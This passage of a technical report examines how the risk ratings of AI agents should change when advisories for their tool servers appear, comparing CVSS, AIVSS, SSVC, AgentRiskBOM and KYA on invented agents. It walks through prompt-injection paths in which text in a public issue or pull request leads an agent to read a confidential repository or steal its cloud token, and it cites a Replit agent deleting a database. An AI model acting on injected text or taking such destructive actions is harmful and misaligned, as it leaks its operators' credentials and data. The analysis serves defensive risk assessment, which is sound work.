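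Analysts make these links by hand, but they can also be made with a fixed table that maps a flaw's CWE class to general attack patterns in CAPEC, another MITRE catalogue, and maps those patterns to ATT&CK techniques. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) tested a widely used version of the table on 39,156 CVE records from 2024. The table assigned at least one technique to 88% of the records, but the median labelled record received eight, and one technique, which involves changing where a computer looks for programs, appeared on 53% of the labelled records. For one cross-site scripting flaw (a way to run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser), the table led through 48 attack patterns to techniques unrelated to the flaw.

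Stricter links can help. Høst and colleagues cite an example in which tighter conditions reduced 84 techniques to two. But a table keyed to weakness classes cannot distinguish between flaws in the same class. The Git server's path and creation flaws are both CWE-22, yet only the creation flaw expands what Agent D can do. This is the best available evidence that a table from weakness classes to agent permissions would fail, and it comes from a field with a shared vocabulary and years of expert work.

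### How accurately models label advisories

A language model that reads the whole description might do better than a table. Høst and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3-70B the instructions from MITRE's method and, separately, a set of records that analysts had labelled, then combined the two resulting lists. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy trained a small classifier on records that MITRE's analysts had labelled, drawn from a collection of 1,207, and also asked larger language models to label records directly.

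| Study | Task | Result on test records |
|---|---|---|
| Høst and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Rank exploitation techniques | Mean average precision 0.65 |
| | Rank primary impacts | Mean average precision 0.50 |
| | Rank secondary impacts | Mean average precision 0.18 |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, trained classifier | Suggest five techniques | Found 67% of the analysts' techniques |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, best language model | Assign techniques | F1 of 0.39 against the analysts |

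Mean average precision is 1 when the correct techniques come first in every list. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that the model found, and a perfect score is also 1.

In Høst and colleagues' results, accuracy falls as questions move from the code towards what an attacker can do afterwards. That fits the argument about deployments, but there are also fewer data for the later questions. Few records have a secondary impact, and almost a quarter of the secondary impacts that the analysts assigned use techniques outside MITRE's written method. The model could not have reached those techniques by following its instructions.

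Both studies depended heavily on expert examples. In a smaller test by Høst and colleagues, the score for exploitation techniques fell from 0.59 with 235 examples to 0.27 with none. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's classifier found 56% of the analysts' techniques after training on 243 expert records and 67% after training on 972. When they added 984 records that a language model had labelled, the share fell to 65%, and the classifier became worse at rare techniques.

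The researchers needed several attempts to establish this. A single comparison suggested that the extra labels did harm, five repetitions with a smaller set suggested that they helped, and a replication found no gain. The results conflicted because of how the researchers chose which version of each trained model to report. Three runs with identical settings had differed by almost five percentage points, so small differences between published classifiers in this field mean little.

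Stronger models might score higher. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's best language model could run on their own server. They list a stronger model among the approaches that might still work. The analysts' labels are also an imperfect standard. An F1 of 0.39 is within the range that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy say is common when two analysts label the same record.

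CIRCL already shows the classifier's suggestions on its public vulnerability site, with a warning that no analyst has verified them. This is reasonable because a person can discard a bad suggestion. Letting a classifier of this accuracy change agents' ratings by itself would be risky. About a third of the techniques analysts assigned were missing from its first five suggestions, and if a widening omitted an effect, the agent's rating would be too low with no sign of a problem.

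A classifier for widenings would need its own expert-labelled examples showing what a flaw adds to what a particular agent can do. The study that collected the 1,856 tool descriptions also assembled 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. Analysts could start with those, but they would have to find or invent several deployments for each flaw, because its effect depends on the agent.

### Attack graphs

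Attack graphs need no table of results, because a program derives the results from the facts of each system. Salomon and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Sheyner and colleagues among the work that showed how separate conditions combine into a harmful outcome. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) explains how MulVAL, an open-source program that many researchers use, applies rules to facts to work out what a system's known flaws make possible. The facts describe the machines, their settings and their known flaws. Each rule states that a consequence follows if certain preconditions hold, and that consequence can then serve as a precondition in another rule.

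A rule for the repository creation flaw could look like this, where `:-` means "if":

```
canRead(Party, Folder) :-
    readsTextFrom(Agent, Party),
    runsAffectedGitServer(Agent),
    gitServerCanReach(Agent, Folder),
    noApprovalGate(Agent).
```

All four conditions hold for Agent D, so anyone who can write a public issue can read the folder that contains its cloud token. The last condition fails for Agent R, because a person has to approve the new repository. A second rule might be that anyone who can read a token through an agent that can send data out can obtain the token. The program would then derive that Agent D's token can be stolen, even if no one had listed that theft as a consequence of the flaw.

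The same procedure can compute *M*, and this is the only one of the three precedents whose entire method carries over. The operator runs the program once with only the deployment's facts, which approximates *E*(*D*), and again with the facts about the unrepaired flaws added. The effects that appear only in the second run are the widening. Approval gates cause no difficulty, and neither do tool combinations, since each tool is another fact.

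MulVAL's rules do not carry over to AI agents because they were written for company networks and don't cover tool servers or approvals. Gandhi and colleagues extended MulVAL for multi-agent applications by adding facts about the tools each agent can use, the data agents pass to one another, and their contact with the internet. They tested it on a trip planner and an automatic email responder, and it found multi-step attacks that ended in stolen data or false information for the user.

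That system takes its list of flaws from a database that the researchers compiled from published attacks on language models. Each record lists a model version, the type of tool involved, whether the model may read or write with it, and how often the attack succeeded. The records connect a weakness to an agent's permissions, and the success rate begins to address the unpredictability of models. But the attack requires the permission rather than adding it. The records also cover attacks on models rather than flaws in packages, so an operator could not look up the Git server advisory there. The facts that describe an application don't include credentials or approval gates.

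Somebody also has to turn every advisory into a rule. *Using Retriever Augmented Large Language Models for Attack Graph Generation* (2024) notes that CVE descriptions contain preconditions and postconditions, but *CVE2AP* (2026) cautions that they are written in ordinary language and leave implicit the individual steps and how they depend on each other. The description of the Git server's path flaw supports both points, since it contains the precondition and the limit of the effect but labels neither.

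*CVE2AP* tries to convert such descriptions automatically into PDDL, a language for planning problems in which every action has stated conditions and effects. In work on vehicle security, *GARAGE* (2026) used four language models to extract events from text. Each event has an actor, an action, a target, and the conditions before and after it, so it has nearly the same form as a reachable effect and lacks only the approval gate. An operator could adapt the format, but results for vehicle components would not show how well models extract the conditions of flaws in agent software.

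An incomplete set of rules is also dangerous because the program returns the same empty result when an effect has no rule as when the flaw cannot harm the agent. An operator who relies on the graph should therefore record which advisories have rules and treat the others as unassessed.

### The nearest published tool

A search of research papers and software projects found no published function that maps advisories and deployment records to widenings. A company could still have one in a commercial product or for internal use.

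Several projects provide part of a general mapping. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) computes risk scores for open-source MCP servers from their weaknesses and known attack patterns. It treats every client as untrusted and does not depend on how the client works, so the Git server would have the same score under Agent R and Agent D. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) links incidents to OWASP's risk categories for agents and stores a reason for each link, but a category such as "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" is not a permission. *AgentFlow* (2026) analyses an agent program's source code to find which agents can call which tools and which tools use which resources. Its results could supply part of a deployment record.

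The nearest match is agent-bom, an open-source scanner that connects agents, tool servers, tools, packages and credentials in one graph. According to Glama's *Blast Radius Analysis*, a user can enter a CVE identifier and get the affected packages, the servers that use them, the agents connected to those servers, and the exposed credentials and tools. A sample in its README traces a critical flaw in a database package to one MCP server and then to the code editor Cursor. The sample lists three credentials as exposed and four tools as "at risk", including one that runs shell commands.

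The scanner adjusts its results by weakness class. It reports credentials as exposed if a flaw lets an attacker run code, but not if the flaw only causes a crash. This is sensible for those two extremes, but the flaws in between have the same problem as CWE-22. The project labels the links in its graph that are inferred rather than observed, and it states that a path in the graph does not prove that anyone can exploit the flaw. Neither the README nor the package page reports a test of how often an attacker could actually use the listed credentials and tools.

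For the Git server advisories, agent-bom should find both Agent R and Agent D if it can read their settings and installed versions. It might miss the most serious effect on Agent D, though. According to the README, it finds credentials through a tool server's environment variables, but Agent D's token is in a file that the Git server can read. The documentation also doesn't describe a step that subtracts what an agent could already do without the flaw. An operator could use the scanner to find the agents that need attention, but would then have to check each one's repository limit, readable files and approvals to work out what the flaw newly allows it to do.

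## Risk ratings and the inputs an advisory can change

After working out what a flaw adds to an agent, an operator still has to rate the risk. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the flaw, so a new advisory provides new inputs, but the score reflects an agent's permissions only if somebody adapts it. Other scores, such as the one in AgentRiskBOM, rate the agent. They include its permissions, but a new advisory may not change any of their inputs. OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) combines a CVSS score with facts about the agent.

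### CVSS for one deployment

Three groups of metrics determine a score in CVSS version 4.0. The base metrics describe how an attacker reaches the flaw, what the attacker needs beforehand, and how much harm the attack does to the vulnerable system and to subsequent systems, meaning any others it affects. The threat group has one metric, exploit maturity, which records whether attackers already use the flaw, a proof of concept exists, or neither is known. Each organisation fills in the environmental metrics, which include a modified version of every base metric and three requirements that record how important confidentiality, integrity and availability are for the system.

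Version 0.5 of AIVSS, published by OWASP in 2025, explains how the CVSS calculator turns these answers into a number. The calculator sorts combinations of answers into groups of similar severity, and experts have given each group a score. If a combination is less severe than the worst one in its group, the calculator subtracts a little from that score. A changed answer may therefore move the score by a tenth of a point, or by much more if it puts the flaw in another group.

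An advisory usually supplies only the base metrics. Exploit maturity can change later without any edit to the advisory, and if an organisation leaves it undefined, CVSS scores the flaw as if attackers already use it. The agent's permissions belong in the modified metrics. CVSS counts only the harm that a successful attack adds, which is close to the definition of a widening, so an assessor who knows the widening can enter it in the modified metrics.

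Neither Agent R nor Agent D has a CVSS score before the Git server advisory, because there is no flaw to score. The table shows four cases after publication. All four use GitHub's ratings for the attack, which works over a network, has low complexity, and requires no special conditions, no privileges and only a passive user. They also keep GitHub's rating of no harm to the server itself, and leave exploit maturity and the three security requirements undefined.

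| Modified harm to other systems | Agent R, path flaw | Agent D, path flaw | Agent R with a second, confidential repository, path flaw | Agent D, creation flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | None | None | High | High |
| Integrity | None | None | Low | Low |
| Availability | None | None | None | None |
| Environmental score | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The first two results are correct for these deployments, because the missing path check adds nothing to what either agent can do. An operator who used the published 6.4 would overstate the change for both. In the third case, the author of a pull request can get Agent R to read the confidential repository. In the fourth, an outsider can get Agent D to read the file with its cloud token.

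The last two cases get the same score, although losing a token that can launch software is usually much worse than exposing one repository. If the assessor counted the outsider's later use of the token as High harm to integrity, Agent D's score would still be only 6.4. The three requirements can't give the cases different scores either, because they affect the score only through harm to the vulnerable system, and none of the four cases involves such harm.

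An assessor could instead treat the whole agent as the vulnerable system. Moving the path flaw's two High values to that system raises the published score from 6.4 to 8.6, even though an attacker can do nothing new. The people who assess an operator's agents would therefore have to agree on what counts as the vulnerable system before comparing scores.

### Exploitation data and decision trees

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list contains flaws that attackers have already used. Both can raise the priority of a repair, but a CVE's EPSS score and KEV status are the same for every agent that runs the affected component. They may also miss some attacks on agents. Most monitoring systems treat an instruction in a public issue as ordinary text, so an attack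 through Agent D might never appear in the data.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree to arrive at an action instead of a numerical score. In CISA's version, an organisation answers questions about known exploitation, whether an attacker could automate the attack, its technical impact, and its effect on the organisation's mission and on public well-being. The answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from tracking the flaw to acting on it immediately.

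CISA has already answered the first three questions in its assessment of the Git server flaw, so only the last answer can differ between Agents R and D. An operator could reasonably judge that misuse of Agent D's token would do more harm to the organisation. But the decision tree has no separate question about tokens, tools or approvals, so they affect the result only if the operator considers them when answering the last question.

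### OWASP's amplification factors

AIVSS accounts for both the flaw and the agent. According to OWASP's specification of version 0.8, an agent's abilities can make an ordinary software flaw more harmful. In its example, a flaw that lets an attacker query a database is already dangerous in a reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw could also interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

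An assessor rates each of ten characteristics of the agent as 0.0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1.0 (full), using the specification's description of each level. For example, tools are rated 0.5 if they can read and write within narrow limits, and 1.0 if they have broad authority over cloud accounts or databases. The two invented agents might receive these ratings.

| Factor | Agent R | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
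| Acting without approval | 0.0, a person approves every write | 1.0, no approvals |
| External tools | 0.5, Git tools in a container | 1.0, including cloud deployment |
| Control through natural language | 1.0, text leads to tool calls | 1.0, text leads to tool calls |
| Use of context | 0.5, one repository and its pull requests | 1.0, files, repositories and public issues |
| Unpredictable behaviour | 0.5, approvals limit its consequences | 1.0, few limits |
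| Opacity | 0.5, partial logs | 0.5, partial logs |
| Memory | 0.5, within one session | 0.5, within one session |
| Changing identity | 0.0, no credentials | 0.0, one fixed token |
| Work with other agents | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | 0.0, fixed configuration | 1.0, writes and launches code |
| Sum | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The values for opacity and memory are assumptions because the two agents' descriptions do not determine them. Another assessor could also choose different values for the other factors. OWASP scores control through natural language as 0.0 in its example of a compromised software library because the attack does not use language, so the values for the same agent can change from one flaw to the next.

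Version 0.5 added up the ten values to get an Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), averaged it with the CVSS score, and multiplied the average by a threat multiplier (ThM):

```
AIVSS_Score = ((CVSS_Base_Score + AARS) / 2) × ThM
```

OWASP weighted the flaw and the agent equally because it considered them equally important and preferred a formula that readers could easily check. Two of the worked examples contain incorrect sums. In the example on misuse of an agent's tools, the ten listed values add up to 7.0, but the document gives 8.5. The correct sum would lower the final score from 8.7 to 8.0. In the example on retained administrator credentials, the values add up to 6.5, but the document gives 7.0.

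Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and no later version appears to have followed by early October. It uses a different formula:

```
AARS  = (10 - CVSS_Base) * (Factor_Sum / 10) * ThM
AIVSS = (CVSS_Base + AARS) * Mitigation_Factor
```

AARS is now the part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 that the agent's characteristics fill. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers use the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if neither is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. OWASP sets the default threat multiplier at 0.97 and the default mitigation factor at 1.00. It also requires a CVSS version 4.0 score, so an operator can't use NIST's version 3.1 score of 9.1 for the Git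 server flaw.

The calculation below uses the partial mitigation factor for Agent R because the agent has a container and approvals, but nobody has tested them against this attack. Version 0.5 had a factor for goal-driven planning instead of the one for natural language, and the calculation gives both factors the same values.

| Input or result for the path flaw | Agent R | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
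| CVSS score | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Sum of factors | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Threat multiplier | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AARS in version 0.8 | 3.6 × 0.35 × 0.97 = 1.22 | 3.6 × 0.70 × 0.97 = 2.44 |
| Mitigation factor in version 0.8 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Score in version 0.8 | 7.62 × 0.83 = 6.3 (Medium) | 8.84 × 1.00 = 8.8 (High) |
| Score in version 0.5 | (6.4 + 3.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 4.8 | (6.4 + 7.0) / 2 × 0.97 = 6.5 |

Agent D's score is more than two points higher in version 0.8 than in version 0.5, although the flaw and the agent are the same. An operator who changed versions would have to recalculate old scores, or the new ones would look like a sudden increase in risk.

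The scores also depend on when the operator calculates them. On the day of the advisory, no public walkthrough was known, which would justify a multiplier of 0.50 and scores of 5.8 for Agent R and 7.7 for Agent D. Cyata's explanation in January would then raise them to 6.3 and 8.8. OWASP sets a high default because attackers can write many attacks on agents in ordinary language and AI systems can increasingly turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. This reasoning is reasonable for prompt injection but barely applies to flaws that require unusual access to a machine.

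Rearranging the formula shows how much a new flaw can move an agent's score. Let *C* be the CVSS score, *m* the mitigation factor, and *k* the sum of factors divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. The AIVSS score is then

*m* × (10*k* + (1 − *k*) × *C*)

An agent's score depends less on the flaw when the agent has more authority. For Agent D, *k* is 0.679, so the formula becomes 6.79 + 0.321*C*. Almost any flaw in Agent D scores at least 6.8, and each point of severity adds about a third of a point, compared with more than half a point for Agent R.

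AIVSS defines no score for an agent without a flaw, so Agents R and D have no AIVSS score before the advisory. An operator could get one by setting *C* to zero, which gives 2.8 for Agent R and 6.8 for Agent D. When the advisory is published, Agent R's score would then rise by 3.5 points and Agent D's by about 2, even though the path flaw doesn't let either agent do anything new.

The score also fails to single out the flaw that matters most for Agent D. The creation flaw, which exposes the cloud token, has a CVSS score of 6.5 and receives 8.9 for Agent D. The path flaw, which adds nothing for this agent, receives 8.8. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same severity band as equivalent, so the two flaws would have equal priority. The amplification argument holds for the creation flaw, whose effect grows with what the agent can reach and send out, but not for the path flaw, because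 Agent D's operator never set the limit that it bypasses.

AIVSS version 0.5 described a plan to replace the CVSS base score with one adjusted for the organisation's environment. The adjusted score for the path flaw would be zero, but the version 0.8 formula would still give Agent D a score of 6.8 unless the operator left out flaws with no effect. An operator should therefore check the precondition before calculating any AIVSS score.

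OWASP acknowledges that a high score can come mainly from the agent. In one of its examples, where an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal, the CVSS score is 2.1 and the AIVSS score is 7.1. OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory in such cases, because a patch alone would not materially reduce the risk. This is consistent with the formula, which would still give 6.3 if the CVSS score were zero. But a rating for known flaws then stays high after the operator has repaired them, and does not show that the repair worked.

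### Linking flaws to agents by hand

The web tool *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* does not use the formula. The user creates an entry for each AI system and marks each of ten AIVSS risk factors as present, none, unsure or not evaluated. The user also builds a library of CVEs from their severity vectors, then chooses which systems each CVE affects and which factors it concerns.

The tool removes combinations in which the factor is absent or the flaw has no severity. It sorts the rest by status, with "present" first, then "unsure", then "not evaluated", and within each status by severity. It assigns priority numbers in that order without adding or multiplying anything, because CVSS scores rank flaws, but equal differences in score do not necessarily mean equal differences in severity.

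If an operator linked the path flaw to a factor present in Agent D, the combination would fall into "High Concern", the category for a confirmed factor and a Medium flaw. The link does not account for repository limits, tokens or approvals. An operator who knew that the flaw adds nothing could omit it, but the tool would not help them find that out.

Flaws are sorted by status before severity, which is a disadvantage for agents that nobody has assessed yet. A Medium flaw linked to a confirmed factor ranks above a Critical flaw in an agent with the status "not evaluated". An operator who has just discovered a second agent on a developer's machine would find its Critical flaws low on the list, perhaps only because the agent is new.

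### Scores built from permissions

Dutta and Moharir calculate AgentRiskBOM's score from six inputs: the agent's autonomy, the risk tier of its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outside systems, the persistence of its memory, and weaknesses in its governance. The last input covers missing approval gates for risky tools, missing logs, no emergency stop, uncontrolled changes to prompts, and credentials with more access than the agent needs.

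Agent D would probably score much higher than Agent R, because it acts without approvals and holds a deployment token. None of the six inputs covers known vulnerabilities, which AgentRiskBOM leaves to the SBOM, so the Git server advisory would not change either agent's score.

Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents, which averaged 53.5 out of 100. AutoGPT scored highest, at 71.0, and was the only agent in the High band. No agent was rated Critical or Low. An operator who looked only at the band would miss most of the seven agents that combined high autonomy with high-risk tools.

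To check the score, Dutta and Moharir wrote a second one that used penalties and different weights. The two scores ranked the agents similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order. However, they placed only six of the 13 agents (46%) in the same one of five named levels. Both scores come from the same researchers and use the same records, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that either measures the likelihood or size of harm. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide what to review first and to detect changes, and they want security reviewers to help set the thresholds.

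*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a more detailed score from Know Your Agents (KYA), an open-source system by Veldt Labs. The score starts at 5 points and adds points for an agent's permissions and circumstances. Each tool that can write adds 4 points, and each tool reserved for administrators adds 8. Running without human oversight adds 30, while approval within each task adds nothing, so this factor alone would separate Agents R and D by 30 points.

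Some combinations then multiply the total. For example, an agent that can run code and accepts text from users gets a multiplier of 1.5. Multipliers can only increase a score, their product can't exceed 2, and the final score can't exceed 100. Scores of 60 or higher are High, and scores of 85 or higher are Critical. Each multiplier has a named code, so a reviewer can see which combination caused the increase.

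Quadri tested the multipliers on six sample agents. The multipliers moved two of them into a higher band, including one that could run code from user input, whose score rose from 63 to 94. Two others were already Critical without the multipliers, and the remaining two stayed in their bands. The samples include no record of harm, so they can't show whether the higher bands were right.

The factor table in *KYA* assigns no points for a known vulnerability. Its supply-chain factor comes closest, since the system classifies an agent's dependencies by how trustworthy their publishers are. An appendix mentions a new vulnerability in an agent's tools as a reason for its score to rise. When the score rises, agents copied from that agent also receive extra points: 8 for a direct copy, 4 for a copy of that copy, and fewer after that. These extra points depend on the agents' ancestry, not their shared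 components, so an increase for Agent D would not raise Agent R's score just because both use the same Git server.

A second part of the KYA score can rise if an attacker exploits a flaw, but only after the agent has misbehaved. It adds up to 50 points for misbehaviour observed in a set period, 24 hours by default, such as attempts to use tools outside the agent's list. It might miss an attack through the path flaw, since the agent would use a permitted Git tool and change only which repository the tool opens.

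| Method | What an advisory can change | Where the agent's permissions enter |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | The whole score | Nowhere |
| CVSS environmental score | The base metrics, which the assessor adapts | Modified metrics, mainly harm to other systems |
| EPSS and KEV | A new estimate, or a listing once attacks occur | Nowhere |
| SSVC | Exploitation, automation and technical impact | The answer about the operator's mission |
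| AIVSS 0.8 | CVSS score and threat multiplier | Mainly the factors for tools and for acting without approval |
| AgentRiskBOM | None of the six inputs | Autonomy, tool tier, exposure and governance |
| KYA | No factor that the table lists | Tools, oversight, data and security capabilities |

Of these methods, only the CVSS environmental score can take a widening directly as input, and it can represent only the severity of the added harm. It has no field for the approval gate that a flaw bypasses or for who gains the ability to trigger an action.

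### Double counting and arbitrary weights

A score that rates both a flaw and the agent it affects can count the same fact more than once. OWASP tells assessors to judge the harm to subsequent systems by everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools and connections. In its tool misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development systems leads to High values for that harm and also helps justify the maximum values for external tools and for work with other agents.

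An assessor can also count approvals twice. Agent R's approvals reduce its autonomy factor to zero and also help justify its lower mitigation factor. Without that second reduction, its score would be 7.6 (High) instead of 6.3 (Medium). OWASP's formula caps the score at 10 but does not correct for double counting. An operator could limit this by recording which fact supports each value and allowing each fact to count only once.

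When an agent handles several types of data, KYA counts only the most sensitive, because handling two less sensitive types as well as medical records does not triple the risk. But it adds up abilities such as running code and using a command line, which Quadri considers worse together than alone. The multipliers then deliberately count some facts a second time, to reflect combinations that are more dangerous than the sum of their parts. Counting them twice is defensible, but the size of each multiplier is a matter of judgement.

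The other numbers have a similar basis. In AIVSS, a lack of adequate logs can add as much to a score as full access to a cloud account, since all ten factors have equal weight. OWASP says in version 0.5 that it chose three levels per factor so that assessors could apply them easily and consistently. It calls the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, a provisional value agreed by the designers and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience. The multiplier for flaws with no known exploit has already fallen from the 0.91 suggested in version 0.5 to 0.50 in version 0.8.

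Quadri likewise says that KYA's weights come from expert judgement, published guidance and attack tests, and that nobody has calibrated them against real incidents. Quadri defends the weights on the grounds that anyone can inspect them and each organisation can make them stricter. Inspection does expose problems. In a banking example, the listed contributions for a loan-review agent add up to 68, and the stated multiplier of 1.25 would raise this to 85, which is Critical, but the paper reports 77, which is High. Unlisted deductions may explain the difference. A medical agent with a score of 84 is labelled Critical, although that band starts at 85.

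Quadri also applied KYA to a public incident from July 2025, in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database. The agent would have scored 91, based on the published account of its permissions. This supports the idea that permissions alone can identify some dangerous agents before anything goes wrong. But Quadri reconstructed the agent after the incident and treats the case as a single data point. A proper test would also need agents with similar scores that caused no harm.

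### Decimal places and tiers

One uncertain answer can be enough to change an agent's band, even though scores with a decimal place suggest that assessors can distinguish small differences. Suppose Agent D's assessor learns that the agent keeps some memory between sessions. The factor for memory rises from 0.5 to 1.0, which raises the AIVSS score for the path flaw from 8.8 to 9.0. That moves it from High to Critical, although the flaw still adds nothing to what the agent can do.

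OWASP describes AIVSS scores as ordinal, meaning that they rank findings, but the distance from 5 to 6 need not equal the distance from 9 to 10. It therefore tells users not to average scores across findings and to ignore differences within a band. It considers differences between bands meaningful, such as the difference between 6.8 and 7.2. But Agent D's change from 8.8 to 9.0 is even smaller and depends on a single half-point answer, so the same caution should apply near band boundaries.

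The formula adds and multiplies CVSS scores, which are also ordinal. OWASP maintains that the result is still useful for ranking. That is possible, but it would need evidence that the ranking matches expert judgement or actual harm. The ten worked examples in version 0.8 have CVSS scores in all four bands from Low to Critical, but seven of their AIVSS scores are Critical and three are High. If most findings end up in the top two bands, the scores give a team little help in deciding what to do first.

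Coarse tiers that only divide up an uncertain score are no more reliable than the score, although they look less precise. The two AgentRiskBOM scores agreed fairly well on the order of agents but much less on their levels. Near a threshold, a small difference in score can move an agent into another tier. It would be better to define each tier by conditions that a reviewer can check without calculating anything.

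An operator might rate an agent High if an outsider can cause serious harm through it without approval, Medium if it isn't High but an outsider can read confidential data through it, and Low otherwise. Agent R would normally be Low. If its container held a second, confidential repository, the path flaw would move it to Medium, and the update would return it to Low. The reviewer could explain both changes by one effect, an outsider's ability to read the second repository. Reviewers might still disagree about what counts as serious harm, but that depends on the organisation, and they could settle it in advance.

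OWASP allows for such a judgement. It is working with partners on a version of SSVC for agents, to be used with AIVSS. It also recommends that a committee classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low, based on AIVSS scores and qualitative judgement, with stricter reviews for higher classes.

The main weakness of tiers is that an agent already in the top tier can't be rated higher when its risk increases. Agent D is High before any advisory appears, and it remains High when the creation flaw lets an outsider steal its cloud token, although the operator then has to cancel the token immediately. An operator who uses tiers therefore has to record new effects next to the tier and send an alert when one appears, even if the tier stays the same.

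## The data re-scoring needs, and at what level of detail

To discover that an outsider can now steal Agent D's token, an operator needs facts that different people hold. The Git server's maintainers know what the flaw does, the operator knows how the agent starts the server, and the cloud provider knows what the token allows. A program that re-scores agents has to join records of these facts, and one out-of-date record can make the result wrong.

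### The records and who holds them

| Record | Who holds it | How to collect it | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components and versions | The agent's machine, or the provider of a hosted server | From a lock file or a list of installed packages, or by asking the provider | At each installation or start, and without notice for hosted servers |
| Which tool calls which code | The author of the tool server | By analysing the source code | At each release |
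| Grants, down to paths and arguments | The operator and the cloud administrator | From settings files, file permissions and the token's role | After any edit, sometimes during a task |
| Whose text the agent reads | The operator and the owners of each site or repository | By listing every source and who can write to it | When a source opens to new people |
| Approval gates and sandboxes | The harness and the operating system | From the running settings, and by attempting a forbidden action | As soon as a user changes a setting |
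| The flaw's preconditions and effects | The maintainers and the people who found it | From the text of the advisory | When somebody revises the advisory |

A project file often allows a range of versions for each package. A lock file records the exact versions that the package manager chose, including those of indirect dependencies, the packages that other packages need. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) studied 2,414 open-source repositories and found that SBOM generators gave accurate lists when they worked from lock files. But pip, a common installer for Python packages, does not write a lock file. The Git server accepts any version of MCP's Python development kit from 2.3 up to but not including 3, according to a copy of its documentation (Model Context Protocol, *mcp-server-git*). Two operators who install the server a month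 apart may therefore get different versions of the kit, and a flaw in the kit might affect only one of them. Without a lock file, they would need to save a list of the installed packages after each installation.

Some components don't appear in such a list because a developer has copied a library's code into another package. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) cites research by Dietrich and colleagues in which tools that rely on project metadata missed flaws in copied code.

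An inventory of hosted servers can go out of date within days. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 464 MCP servers on the internet in a July 2026 count, and 193 of them (41.6%) were missing from the next count three days later. Some may have been only temporarily offline, but an operator who had connected Agent D to one of the missing servers would still have to check its address again before relying on its inventory record.

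Pandey and colleagues found that most skill authors declare no tools and that many declarations are incomplete, so the operator also has to read each grant from the system that enforces it. Input sources are easy to overlook because nobody sets them up as permissions. For example, if the owner makes Agent R's repository public, far more people can open pull requests, even though Agent R's settings haven't changed.

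An approval gate can disappear even faster. A developer can turn off approval for a command in the harness, and the deployment record will still list the gate. To catch this, the harness could report its settings at the start of each session. The operator could also have the agent regularly attempt a harmless action that the gate should stop.

Even listing the relevant flaws from published advisories takes manual work. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* searched the NVD for "MCP" in February 2026 and found 116 entries, but judged that only 35 directly concerned open-source MCP servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 24 validated flaws, most of them without an exact publication date. An operator could use that collection to test a matching program, but not to work out when each agent's rating should have changed.

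### One flaw at five levels

The operator can join these records in more or less detail. Suppose three agents run version 2025.9.25 of the Git server, which lacks the path check but no longer has the tool for creating repositories. Agent R's operator has set the repository limit, and Agent D's operator has not. The third, Agent W, drafts documentation on a machine with several repositories. Its operator copied a settings file that starts the Git server with the repository limit, then configured the harness to refuse all Git tools because the agent doesn't need them.

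At the package level, a program compares the installed version with the advisory. All three agents match, although the flaw adds nothing to what any of them can do. This level needs only a list of packages, but the version range has to be correct. OSV's automatic copy of the CVE Program's record still listed 2025.12.17 as the fixed version after an update in July 2026.

The tool-server level adds the settings that the server started with. Agent D's server started without a repository limit, so there is nothing to bypass and the advisory doesn't apply. An operator can't infer this setting from the package. The package page *mcp-server-git 2026.1.14* has an example for the editor Zed that omits the limit and one for the coding assistant Zencoder that includes it. Two agents in the same company may differ because their developers copied different examples. A program can read the settings files,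 but it has to read them again each time a server starts.

The tool level adds the list of tools that the harness allows, and this clears Agent W. The flaw affects every tool that takes the argument `repo_path`, the location of a repository. All of the Git server's tools take it, so an agent that may call any of them stays flagged. This level is more selective for the overwriting flaw, which affects only the tools for showing differences and switching versions. The operator has to update the list with each release, and the tools may change, according to the server's documentation.

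At the level of arguments and resources, the program compares the values an argument can take with the resources the server can reach. Agent R's container holds only the repository under review, so the program clears Agent R at this level. Someone has to keep a list of the repositories the server can reach and update it whenever a person or a script copies one into the container.

The session level covers temporary changes. Suppose one review concerns a private library, and a script copies the library's repository into Agent R's container for an hour. During that hour, the author of the pull request can have Agent R read the library without approval. A record of the agent's usual setup would not show this access, so the harness has to log what each session adds. The operator has to store these logs securely because they list private files.

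| Level | Fact it adds | Agents flagged | Error in an ordinary review | Error in the review of the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Installed version | R, D, W | R, D and W wrongly flagged | D and W wrongly flagged |
| Tool server | Repository limit | R, W | R and W wrongly flagged | W wrongly flagged |
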